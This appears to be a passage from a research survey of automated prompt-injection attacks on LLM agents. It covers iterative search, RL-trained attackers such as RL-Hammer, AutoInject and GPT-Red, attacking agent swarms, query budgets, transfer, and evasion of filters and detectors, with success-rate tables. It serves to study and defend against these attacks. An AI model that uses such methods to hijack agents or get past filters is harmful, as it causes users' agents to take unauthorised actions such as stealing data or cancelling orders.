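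Longer searches may add little. Wang, Xiang and colleagues allowed up to 12 rounds of revision, but the average scores levelled off within the first few.

Chen and colleagues also studied how revising a payload affects processing inside Qwen3.5-27B. Across 90 AgentDojo attempts, they measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Successful payloads received more attention than failed ones in the model's middle-to-late layers, and successive revisions increased the attention a payload received.

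To test whether this attention causes the hijacking, they blocked attention to the payload in those layers. The agent's behaviour changed in 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 when they blocked it in earlier layers and 3 in later ones. This difference fits their explanation, but the numbers are small, and 19 of the 28 attacks still worked.

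## Experiments with trained attackers and groups of attacking agents

The searches described so far may give the attacker model a history of failures or a bank of templates, but they never change its weights, so the model itself does not get better at writing payloads. Reinforcement learning retrains the model as it attacks. The model writes payloads, the software tests them on the target agent, and training makes the successful wording more likely in future. This is still a black-box attack because training needs only the target's behaviour.

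### Turning success or failure into a training signal

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each attack goal, the attacker model writes a group of payloads, often eight. Each payload earns a reward of 1 if the agent carries out the goal and 0 if it does not. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

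Training makes payloads with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the attacker writes eight payloads telling the tutoring assistant to log a false heart rate, and one works. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful payload has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the eight queries.

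Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, work out how often a group contains both a success and a failure, which is the condition for learning:

P(informative group) = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

Here s is the chance that one payload works and K is the number of payloads in the group. With eight payloads, about 57% of groups are informative if s is 10%, about 8% if s is 1%, and less than 1% if s is 0.1%. Against a strong model, an untrained attacker may use its whole budget without a single success, which Yin and colleagues call the cold-start problem. The following studies each deal with this problem differently.

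### RL-Hammer: an easy target beside the hard one

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker trained with ordinary GRPO reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 60% against Llama 3.1 8B, an undefended open model. The ASR stayed near zero against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which is trained to ignore injected instructions. Training on the easy model before a harder one did not help, because the attacker had already settled on payloads that worked only on the easy model.

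However, the researchers noticed that partway through training on the easy model, the attacker occasionally wrote a payload that also worked on the defended model. Their method, RL-Hammer, therefore tests every payload on both models from the start. A payload earns 1 if it works on both, α if it works only on the defended model, 1 − α if it works only on the easy model, and 0 if it fails on both. The weight α is fixed between 0 and 1. Success on the easy model gives the attacker an early training signal, and the rare payload that works on both models earns more.

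Wen and colleagues also removed a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, and they gave no reward to payloads that broke a required format. Without the format rule, the attacker wrote very long, repetitive text.

The researchers used a separate attacker for each target, each a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each attacker on 310 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark and tested it on 100 others. The table gives the share of those 100 cases in which the attack succeeded.

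| Target model | ASR, plain instruction | ASR, RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |

The paper's text gives a figure of at least 80% on every target, but its results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are lower. Training the attacker for GPT-5 required GPT-5-mini as an extra target.

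These rates depend on a large number of training queries. Training used eight payloads for each of 310 goals in each of 40 passes through the data, or 99,200 payloads in total, and the software had to test each one on both the easy and the hard target. Wen and colleagues list the number of queries as a limitation and add that a model provider might notice so many hostile queries and ban the attacker. Once trained, though, the attacker can write a payload for a new goal without querying the target again.

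InjecAgent is also an easy setting for an attacker, because the agent has only two tools and one of them is the tool the attacker wants it to call. On AgentDojo, where the agent has every tool in the environment, RL-Hammer's ASR was 51% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some attacks failed because of the agents' limited ability. When the researchers gave the agents the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, GPT-4o completed only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%.

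Each RL-Hammer training run tended to produce payloads that followed one pattern, though the pattern sometimes differed between runs. In one run, a language-model judge rated 96% of the payload pairs it compared as using the same strategy. The pattern was often fixed text before and after the attacker's goal, so an attacker could reuse that text without the trained model.

Wen and colleagues then added a reward for diversity. When the reward measured overlap in wording, the attacker changed capital letters and swapped words. When it measured similarity of meaning, the attacker put an irrelevant question in front of the same instruction. The judge now rated only 1% of pairs as using the same strategy, and ASR was still 99%, but when the researchers read the payloads, they found the same underlying attack. Automatic diversity scores for trained attackers therefore need checking by hand.

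### Moving through targets in order of difficulty

An easy target helps only if some of the attacks that work on it also work on the hard one. *PISmith* (2026) reports that RL-Hammer does less well on harder benchmarks, such as those with long documents. PISmith is a training method that explores more and gives each success more weight when successes are scarce, but it still needs some successes. Yin and colleagues, who include some of PISmith's developers, ran both methods directly against two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, and both methods had an attack success rate of 0%.

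Their solution was to train one attacker, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, against GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. Before each change of target, they froze the attacker and checked that it already had some success against the next one. They then tested the trained attacker on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases, and let it write ten payloads per case. At least one payload worked in 93.8% of cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra. Of all the individual payloads, 69.6% worked on Luna and 18.3% on Terra.

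Attack success depended heavily on the choice of intermediate targets, and training against an easy model did not always help the attacker against a harder one. The ten-payload ASR on Luna was 87.5% when the series of targets began with GPT-5-nano, but 1.4% when it began with GPT-4o-mini. When the series for Terra skipped Luna, the ten-payload ASR on Terra was 1.6%.

The overall figures are slightly inflated because they include the GitHub tasks the attacker trained on. On the two kinds of task it had not seen, the attacker succeeded in 45.0% and 31.7% of cases on Terra.

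RL-Hammer may have failed here partly because its target, still Llama 3.1 8B, was easy to attack. *Heads of Security* (2026) keeps the joint training but pairs Luna with gpt-oss-20b, a newer open model.

### AutoInject: ranking the failures

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, extract a signal from the failures themselves. Their method, AutoInject, remembers the best payload so far and asks a second model, usually GPT-4o-mini, whether each new payload is more likely to succeed. The probability that the second model assigns to "yes" becomes part of the reward:

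reward = 0.7 × attack success + 0.3 × user task completed + γ × comparison score

Eight failed payloads can now earn eight different rewards, so GRPO can rank them. The weight γ falls from 0.8 to 0.1 as the search uses up its budget, so real outcomes count for more later. The comparison score has the same weakness as TAP's judge, because it is a model's prediction and may be wrong about the target.

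AutoInject's attacker has only 1.5 billion parameters. It adds up to 30 tokens to the end of a fixed, handwritten payload, and trains separately on each pair of user task and attacker goal. It can make up to 260 queries per pair, and training stops early if the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's goal. AutoInject resembles a search more than a reusable attacker in that its score comes from the pairs it trained on, whereas RL-Hammer was tested on cases that were new to its attacker.

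The next table covers all 949 pairs in AgentDojo for every model except Claude, which the researchers tested only on the 144 banking pairs. They accessed Claude through a service with its own filter.

| Target model | ASR, best handwritten payload | ASR, AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 39.6% |
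| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |

AutoInject could try up to 260 payloads per pair, while the handwritten payloads were fixed, so the table does not isolate the benefit of training. A separate test on the banking tasks does isolate it. On GPT-4.1-nano, an untrained attacker that sampled many payloads broke 90.5% of pairs, and the full method broke 97.7%. On the more resistant GPT-5-nano, the untrained attacker broke 17.4%, an attacker trained without the comparison score broke 25.0%, and the full method broke 36.6%. Learning from failures helps most where successes are rare, which is consistent with the formula for informative groups.

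The comparison with tree search is less clear. On Qwen3-4B, AutoInject reached 42.5%, while TAP reached 36.6% with Hofer and colleagues' weaker attacker model, GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP did slightly better than AutoInject. A small trained model with help from GPT-4o-mini seems to do about as well as a much larger model not trained to attack.

AutoInject also appeared to make agents better at their users' tasks. GPT-5-nano completed 80% without an attack and 90% with one. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr attribute the increase to the part of AutoInject's reward that depends on the agent completing the user's task. They give credit for a pair if any attempt on it both completes the user's task and carries out the attack, so repeated attempts probably account for some of the increase.

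AutoInject succeeded on 7 of 32 difficult pairs against the defended Meta-SecAlign-70B, while the best handwritten payload succeeded on one. This shows that the defence can fail, but 32 pairs give only a rough estimate of how often.

The limited evidence on diversity again suggests repetition. The attacker kept producing nonsensical endings built around the same unusual word. One of these endings worked on 70 of the 949 pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on only two on GPT-5-nano. The researchers think the word may have come from examples in the attacker's instructions, in which case the attacker did not discover it through training.

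### GPT-Red: training the attacker and the defender together

OpenAI's GPT-Red uses self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents learn from the same contests. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe each round roughly as follows:

1. The software picks a task, a defender model, an attacker goal and a place for the payload, such as one tool result.
2. The attacker drafts payloads in a file and tests them on the defender, revising as it goes.
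3. It submits a final payload. Automatic checks give it zero reward if it has broken the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the payload in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if its goal succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task. Training then updates both.

GPT-Red's training avoids the cold start in several ways. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, so it could already write capable attacks. Its opponents included older models, and a defender that trains alongside it is also weaker early in training than later. In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate rose as it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist that strategy.

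GPT-Red has more information than many real attackers. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original tool result. After a test, it sometimes also receives a record of everything the defender did and the defender's token probabilities. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access because the weights stay hidden, but someone who has only planted a payload in a web page would have none of this information.

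Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models, so few outside researchers could repeat it. OpenAI describes it as the largest documented training run for safety.

Training against several defenders also produced more varied attacks. The attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies when trained against a single defender, as RL-Hammer did, but learned to test each defender for its particular weakness when trained against many that resisted different attacks. The researchers trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. These attacks often failed on the other defenders, which shows that the attacker was tailoring its payloads, but not how many distinct strategies it had.

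Late in training, the attacker began to imitate the defender's written reasoning. Ye and colleagues independently found the same weakness, and their account of role confusion offers an explanation. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of direct injections of this kind, while GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 more often than the human attackers or GPT-5.5 did in scenarios from a public competition. After practising in a simulation, it also persuaded an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut an item's price to $0.50, order an expensive item and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

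Against GPT-5.6, GPT-Red's average ASR in the competition scenarios fell below 4%. The researchers ran this test without the protections that surround OpenAI's products, which made it harder for the model, but GPT-5.6 had already learned from GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues partly addressed this by withholding whole datasets and the strongest half of a set of attacks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, so about 11% to 50% succeeded, far more than in the competition scenarios.

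Yin and colleagues' small attacker succeeded with 18.3% of single payloads against GPT-5.6 Terra. The rates in the two studies are not directly comparable, because the studies used different tasks and may have used different versions and settings of GPT-5.6. But if Terra received the training against GPT-Red that Wallace and colleagues describe, that training did not fully protect it from a separately trained attacker.

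### A swarm of attacking agents

Kurakin and colleagues went back to leaving the attacker's weights alone and instead had several copies of a model share what they learned. Their system runs eight teams of two agents. Each agent can test up to 20 payloads, for a maximum of 320 queries per scenario. The agents work in parallel, and besides testing payloads they can:

- read rankings of the best payloads so far, both within their team and across all teams;
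- post notes to their team's whiteboard;
- read those notes in full, along with summaries of the other teams' whiteboards.

Each team also starts with a strategy from a database, which stores a description of each strategy and examples of past successes. The agents may depart from their starting strategy. When a search succeeds with a payload that fits no stored strategy, a language model can write a new entry. For most experiments, Kurakin and colleagues filled the database in advance by attacking an older Gemini model and did not update the database during the experiments.

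The partial-credit score introduced earlier guides the agents. Each argument of a tool call counts equally towards the part of the score given for arguments. A tenth of an argument's credit is for including it, and the rest is for its value. If the tutoring assistant calls the health tracker with no readings, the payload scores 0.40, and with one correct reading out of three it scores 0.60. Text arguments earn credit according to how many characters they share with the intended text.

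This score helps an agent repair a payload that almost works. It doesn't help with the earliest failures, because every payload that fails to trigger the right tool scores zero. At that stage, the agents have to rely on the target's response and each other's notes.

### How well models resisted the swarm

The main test used the 100 scenarios described earlier, which had harmless attacker goals. The strongest attacker was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which could not see the target's reasoning. ARR is the share of scenarios in which every query failed.

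| Target model | ARR after 150 queries | ARR after the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, and the swarm broke nearly every scenario on all of them. Argon was far more resistant, but the swarm's successes against it showed no sign of levelling off. The swarm broke 13 scenarios on Argon with the first 150 queries and another 21 with the remaining 170.

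Stronger attackers lowered ARR, but most of the effect came from one model, Argon. With Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash as attackers, ARR after 150 queries averaged 42%, 42% and 39% across the seven targets. With Argon as the attacker, it fell to 23%. When Argon was the target, none of the Flash attackers broke any scenario within 150 queries. Kurakin and colleagues observed that Argon's agents checked the rankings more often, converged on promising ideas sooner, and were better at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's task.

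Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because the paper reports two ARRs, 11% and 17%, for the same pairing of Gemini 3.8 Flash as attacker and 3.6 Flash as target.

Showing the target's reasoning to a 3.8 Flash attacker had a smaller effect than replacing that attacker with Argon. Visible reasoning lowered ARR by 12 percentage points when the target was 3.8 Flash, and from 70% to 68% when it was 3.7 Flash. With the reasoning hidden, switching to Argon lowered ARR to 34% for 3.8 Flash and 31% for 3.7 Flash.

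Gemini 3.8 Flash had an ARR of 34% when the Argon swarm used the prepared, frozen database and 35% when it used an empty one, so the stored strategies gave the swarm almost no help. ARR fell to 5% when the database started empty but the swarm could add to it after every success. An attacker that applies what it learned from one victim to the next may therefore be much more dangerous than the main table suggests. Kurakin and colleagues do not report the same experiment with Argon as the target.

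The study also did not compare the swarm with a single agent given all 320 queries. The results show what a strong model can do with this system, but not how much of its success comes from teamwork.

Several features of the test favoured the attacker. For the Gemini models, the researchers switched off all defences outside the model, such as filters. The goals were harmless, and the software scored only the target's next turn, whereas many real attacks need several tool calls. The 66% figure therefore measures how well Argon alone ignores instructions in tool results, not the chance that an attacker could steal data from a Google product.

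A smaller test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios came closer to normal use. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had Google's external defences switched on. The swarm method broke 6 of the 80 scenarios within 25 queries. An existing open-source attack from Prompt Siren, a testing framework from Meta's researchers, broke 2. A gap of four scenarios is too small to establish which method is better.

In the main experiments, GLM-5.3 had broken about 89% of scenarios on the same target. The drop to 6 of 80 in the AgentDojo test may not be due to the external defences, because that test also used harmful goals and a sixth as many queries, and the researchers did not test these changes separately.

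## How many queries an attack needs, and where they are made

The searches and trained attackers described so far write payloads in different ways, but they address the same mathematical problem, which Hofer and colleagues set out formally. In simplified notation, let P(success | t, z) be the probability that the agent performs the attacker's action when it works on task t and reads payload z. An attacker who knows the task wants the payload that makes this probability as high as possible:

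best payload = the z that maximises P(success | t, z)

An attacker who does not know the task takes n sample tasks and maximises the sum:

best universal payload = the z that maximises P(success | t₁, z) + … + P(success | tₙ, z)

For example, an attacker might compare two universal payloads on ten requests to the tutoring assistant. Payload A always works on five of the requests and never on the other five. Payload B works half the time on all ten. Both sets of success rates sum to 5, so the payloads are equally good by this formula. But if the attacker can keep trying, B will eventually succeed on every request, while A will never succeed on more than five.

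An attacker with the model's weights can compute the probability of a given output directly, but a black-box attacker has to estimate it by running the agent and counting successes. Ma and colleagues therefore score a payload by the number of user tasks on which it works, while Shen and colleagues use the share of 20 user requests on which it works. Shen and colleagues' formal statement also limits the payload's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text.

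### What one query reveals

An attacker learns least from a query when the result shows only whether the attack succeeded. If a payload has a 50% chance of success, the result provides one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. If the chance is 1%, the result provides only about 0.08 bits on average, because the attacker could nearly always have guessed that the payload would fail.

Ma and colleagues get more information from these results by testing each payload on every user task that reads the same content, such as one hotel review, which gives the attacker a count of successes. The number of tasks in the experiment is fixed, so a payload that succeeds six times is clearly better than one that succeeds three times. A real attacker who counts incoming payments does not know how many agents read the review, so a poor payload could look good just because more agents read it that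 week.

A partial score, such as the one Kurakin and colleagues used, also distinguishes between failures. The software needs a record of the agent's tool calls to calculate it, and few real attackers would have one. The record is more informative than the score because it shows which part of the call was wrong.

If the agent's reasoning is also visible, the attacker may learn why a payload failed. This helped Gemini 3.8 Flash attack a second copy of itself, as described earlier, but more information does not always improve an attack. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of extra feedback on attacks against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, a filter that removes suspicious sentences. When the attacker model received only success counts, the attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases. When it also received the filter's internal scores and was told whether the filter had removed each payload or the agent had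 ignored it, the success rate fell to 23.4%. According to Ma and colleagues, the attacker model concentrated on getting text past the filter, and the resulting payloads were worse at directing the agent. The difference is about 18 of 389 cases, and each setup was run only once, so this is only weak evidence that the extra feedback made the attack less successful.

The success rate on the travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7% when the attacker could see success or failure for each user task and write a separate payload for it. Some of this gain may come from tailoring the payloads rather than from the feedback.

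### Why the best-looking payload is often overrated

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a payload may work on one run and fail on the next. Repeating the test gives a better estimate, but the improvement is slow. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an estimated success rate, is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true success rate and n is the number of tests. If p is 50% and n is 20, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a result of 40% or 60% would be unremarkable.

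A search adds to this problem because it keeps the highest-scoring payloads, and some of those scores are high by luck. If 30 payloads each work 20% of the time and a search tests each one five times, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds three or more times. The search would then select a payload that appears to work at least 60% of the time, although its true rate is 20%. Comparing more payloads makes the error larger.

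New tests of the chosen payload, like the six that Hofer and colleagues ran, correct this error. Shen and colleagues' results suggest how much new tests can lower the measured ASR. With a prompt-level defence in place, their TIP search on the booking tool stopped after 820 queries, short of its apparent limit of 2,580. The search should stop early only when a data-theft payload succeeds in at least 80% of its 20 trials, but the payload's final ASR was 61%. Luck may not explain the whole drop, because the search tested payloads on a mixture of three models.

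With 320 queries, an attacker can test 320 payloads once each or 16 payloads 20 times each. The first approach suits an attacker who needs a single success, while the second suits one who wants to plant one payload where many agents will read it. Kurakin and colleagues require only one success, so their figures can include payloads that would rarely work a second time.

### Repeated attempts

If each try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

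1 − (1 − p)^k

Universal TAP has an ASR of 4.7% against GPT-5, so the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds is 1 − 0.953⁴, or about 17.5%. This assumes that every task is equally difficult, but real tasks vary.

Hofer and colleagues also measured how many task pairs each attack broke at least once. Single-task TAP broke about 14% of pairs and universal TAP broke 30%, although their ASRs were similar (4.5% and 4.7%). The researchers call this measure Success@N and set N to 4, for the four searches they ran, but it must also include the six tests of each payload, which makes 24 trials per pair. With only four trials at 4.7% each, universal TAP would break 18.8% of pairs on average even if it never broke the same pair twice.

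For 24 trials, the formula predicts that about 67% of pairs would break under single-task TAP and 69% under universal TAP. The measured figures are far lower because the successes were concentrated in a minority of pairs. Universal TAP had about 90 successes in 1,920 trials, spread over 24 pairs, or nearly four per broken pair. Single-task TAP had about 86 successes on roughly 11 pairs, or nearly eight per broken pair. Hofer and colleagues conclude that tailored payloads work on fewer tasks than universal payloads, but more reliably.

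Repeated tries help an attacker less when scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose one of ten scenarios has a success rate of 47% per try and the other nine have a rate of zero, so the average is 4.7%. Four tries have a 92% chance of breaking the vulnerable scenario, so the attacker breaks about 9% of the ten on average, and further tries can never raise this above 10%. If all ten scenarios had a rate of 4.7%, four tries would break 17.5% of them on average.

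Yin and colleagues' results on GPT-5.6 Terra show the same effect. Their attacker's payloads succeeded 18.3% of the time, so by the formula ten payloads would break 87% of cases, but they broke only 45.0%.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than one who makes independent attempts. Kurakin and colleagues' swarm of attacking agents broke 13% of scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. If the chance of success per query had stayed constant, the swarm would have broken about 26% within 320 queries, but it broke 34%. The early queries may have been less effective because the agents were still trying strategies from their database. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, the predicted and measured figures were both 90%, perhaps because learning made up for the harder scenarios.

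An attacker can also repeat a payload across victims. Shen and colleagues describe a hypothetical tool that agents call a million times a day. A payload with a 1% success rate would succeed 10,000 times a day on average. This average is the same whether or not the risk is spread evenly, so an average ASR is more useful for estimating total harm than for estimating how long it will take to compromise a particular agent.

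### Comparing query budgets

The table gives one result for each of the main methods. Calls to the attacker model are not included.

| Method | Query budget | What one query tests | Feedback | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, single-task | About 105 payloads per search, some tested more than once | The agent's first response | Judge's score, reply and tool calls | GPT-5 | 4.5% of trials; about 14% of task pairs |
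| AutoDojo | 6 new payloads per goal, each tested on several user tasks | One agent run | Number of successes | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% of cases |
| TIP | 20 to 100 queries used per tool | One agent run on one user request | Share of successes | Small open models from 2024 | 95% to 100% of trials |
| IterInject | Up to 70 attempts per case | One agent run | Type of failure, with an explanation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.8% of AgentDojo cases |
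| Agent swarm | 320 queries per scenario | One model turn | Partial score and response | Gemini 4 Argon | 34% of scenarios |
| AutoInject | 260 queries per task pair | One payload on one task pair | Success, user task completed and comparison score | GPT-5-nano | 11.5% of task pairs |
| RL-Hammer | 99,200 training payloads, each tested on at least two models | One payload on one model | Success or failure on each model | GPT-5 | 72% of new InjecAgent cases |

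TAP's published settings appear to allow at most 105 queries, with nine payloads in the first round and 24 in each of the next four. The query budgets leave out some preparation, such as the queries used to fill the swarm's strategy database. AutoDojo started from existing payloads, including some from RL-Hammer, which needs many training queries.

No two rows are comparable enough to rank the methods. TAP and RL-Hammer both attacked GPT-5, but RL-Hammer did so in InjecAgent's much easier two-tool setting. TAP, AutoDojo, IterInject and AutoInject all used AgentDojo, but with different target models. In addition, a query may be either a single model turn or a complete agent run, which can involve many turns.

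Comparisons within a study are safer. Kurakin and colleagues gave the same attacker the same budget against seven targets, so the gap between Argon and the open models is meaningful. Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo and four rival methods equal numbers of agent runs. On undefended GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 52.4% of cases and the best rival in 23.1%. The small budget disadvantaged the methods that train an attacker, and one of them, PISmith, improved substantially when Ma and colleagues retested it with its published training schedule. AutoDojo still did best against eight defences.

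Extra queries help more against some targets than others. Against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 26.0% of cases after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Its success rate levelled off by the sixth round on the banking and Slack tasks but kept rising on the travel tasks. An attacker who stopped after a few queries would achieve most of AutoDojo's success but miss most of the swarm's success on Argon, where the success rate had not levelled off after 320 queries.

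### Trials on the victim's system or on a copy

An attacker who tests payloads on the victim's live agent has to plant each one and wait for the agent to read it, so a search with hundreds of queries could take a long time. The attacker may also see only the successes. The agent might warn its user about a suspicious instruction, and the operator might keep logs. Shen and colleagues argue that discovery is unlikely because a failed injection usually produces a normal answer, which lets the attacker try again. Their argument is strongest for a hostile tool provider, who can change the payload each time the agent calls the tool.

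The attacker can avoid these risks by searching for a payload on a copy of the victim's agent. Anyone with an account can usually query the same commercial model that the agent uses. The victim sees none of these trials, although the model's provider might notice them. But the copy may lack the victim's system prompt, tools and defences, so a payload that works on it may fail on the real agent.

*QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack that makes such a copy more accurate. The "query" in the title is the user's request, not a test of a payload. The victim installs a malicious tool whose description is the payload. A coding agent processes its tools' descriptions with every request, so the payload can take effect even if the agent never calls that tool for its stated purpose.

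The search depends on the agent's internal prompt, which consists of its system prompt and built-in tool descriptions and stays the same whatever the user asks. Some coding agents are open source, so anyone can read their prompts. People have extracted the prompts of others and posted them in public collections. The attacker model uses the internal prompt to write a tool description that resembles the built-in ones, then revises it based on the agent's responses. Xie and colleagues did not show the attacker model the user requests that led to those responses, so that it would look for general weaknesses rather than tailor the description to particular requests.

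The researchers used leaked prompts to simulate five coding agents, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model in each. The average success rate was 70% with 2 sample user requests in the search, 82% with 4 and 87% with 8, compared with 50% for the best rival method. The total number of queries was larger than the number of sample requests because the search tested many descriptions on each request.

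Xie and colleagues report that descriptions developed in the simulation also hijacked real coding agents. But the percentages come from the simulation, where the researchers judged each attack by the agent's first response. A real product may ask the user to approve a command before running it. Even so, the results suggest that operators should not rely on keeping a system prompt secret.

### Transfer between models

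An attacker who cannot copy the target's model can search for a payload on another model and hope that it transfers. Hofer and colleagues tested this with GCG, the white-box method that produces garbled text. They took payloads that had worked on Qwen3-4B in 20 task pairs and tried them on seven other models without further search.

| Model | ASR, single-task GCG | ASR, universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
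| Qwen3-4B, used for the search | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The payloads kept between about a third and three quarters of their effect on the other Qwen models, even though the largest has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the source model. They had almost no effect on models from other developers. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training matter more for transfer than size. They used only one source model, and searching on several at once might produce payloads that transfer better.

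The low rates on closed models may also reflect resistance to prompt injection in general. GPT-5 resisted most payloads even when TAP searched on it directly, so a payload from any source would probably do badly. The test does not separate this general resistance from resistance to transferred payloads.

How often a readable payload succeeds can also depend on the model family. In Shen and colleagues' tests on the product tool, payloads from TAP succeeded 98% of the time on Qwen2.5-72B, but 9% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and never on Llama 3.3 70B. TIP's payloads succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three. TIP's search chose a model at random from three families for each user request, so a payload could score well only if it worked on more than one family.

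Shen and colleagues tested transfer only on open models from 2024, which is too narrow a range to support their conclusion from this result that TIP exploits a weakness common to all language models. In other work, AgentVigil's templates transferred poorly from o3-mini to GPT-4o, and in a public competition, 95 human-written attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model.

### Attacks without queries to the target

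Some attacks send no test queries to the target. One example is ToolHijacker, which Hofer and colleagues describe as an automated method for tricking agents into selecting malicious tools. The attacker adds a tool whose description they have prepared on substitute models. According to Xie and colleagues, ToolHijacker is limited to a particular category of user task, whereas QueryIPI aims to work on any request.

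The original version of TopicAttack also uses no feedback from the target. A language model writes an invented conversation that moves gradually from the user's topic to the attacker's instruction. Ma and colleagues added a feedback loop to compare TopicAttack with other methods on an equal budget.

The simplest attack of this kind is a fixed payload that someone else has already written. On undefended GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's handwritten payload succeeded in 58.6% of Ma and colleagues' cases, compared with 52.4% for AutoDojo. AutoDojo started from a set of payloads that included AgentDojo's, but it could still score lower because the researchers required it to return a new one, whereas a real attacker would use whichever worked best.

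The same handwritten payload succeeded in 6.9% of cases on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5. AutoDojo raised these rates to 8.7% and 1.8%, about seven more cases on the first model and six more on the second. An attacker can therefore hijack a weak agent without any test queries, while a short search against a more resistant agent may raise the success rate very little.

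## Tests of whether natural wording gets past detectors

Most of the success rates so far come from agents with no filter. If the operator adds one, a payload has to pass the filter and still get the model to follow its instructions. Researchers often claim that payloads in natural language do this well. The claim is hard to assess because "natural" can mean at least three things, and different kinds of filter respond to different ones.

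### Three meanings of naturalness

Wording is probable if a language model can easily predict each word from the words before it. A payload resembles the surrounding content if it matches the document around it in topic, format and tone. It lacks instruction-like phrasing if it does not tell its reader to do anything.

A text can have one of these properties without the others. In the tutoring example, a polite sentence telling the assistant to log a heart rate has probable wording, but it is a command and is unrelated to a booking. A reference number made of random letters is improbable, yet it belongs in a booking confirmation. A reminder to bring a calculator also belongs there, although it is an instruction.

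| Detector | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | How improbable the wording is |
| Trained classifier | Whatever separated attacks from harmless text in its training examples, often commands and typical attack vocabulary |
| Judge model | Whatever its instructions tell it to look for, such as commands or a poor fit with the user's task |
| Rewriting or summarising filter | No particular property; it rewords all incoming text, which stops payloads that depend on exact wording |
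| Human reader | Possibly all three properties, if somebody reads the raw tool result |

People rarely read raw tool results. When Shen and colleagues demonstrated their phishing attack in a code editor, the user saw only the agent's answer, which contained the attacker's link. They describe their payloads as plausible to human readers, but their evidence is cosine similarity, which measures how alike two texts are after a model converts them into lists of numbers. Over 100 test cases, their payloads scored closer to legitimate tool responses than rival methods' payloads did. This is evidence that the payloads resemble legitimate responses, but not that a person would miss them.

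Trained classifiers can mistake harmless text for an attack when it uses attack vocabulary. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, tested a widely available classifier from the company ProtectAI on attacks mixed with 100 harmless queries that used similar vocabulary. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, was 0.709, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

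A second detector, which used the internal activity of the small model Qwen3-4B, scored 0.993 on the same texts. This suggests that the internal activity contains information about an attack that the classifier cannot get from the text. However, most of the attacks were direct injections. A white-box attack designed to fool the second detector also cut its detection rate from 100% to 48% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

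### How a perplexity filter works

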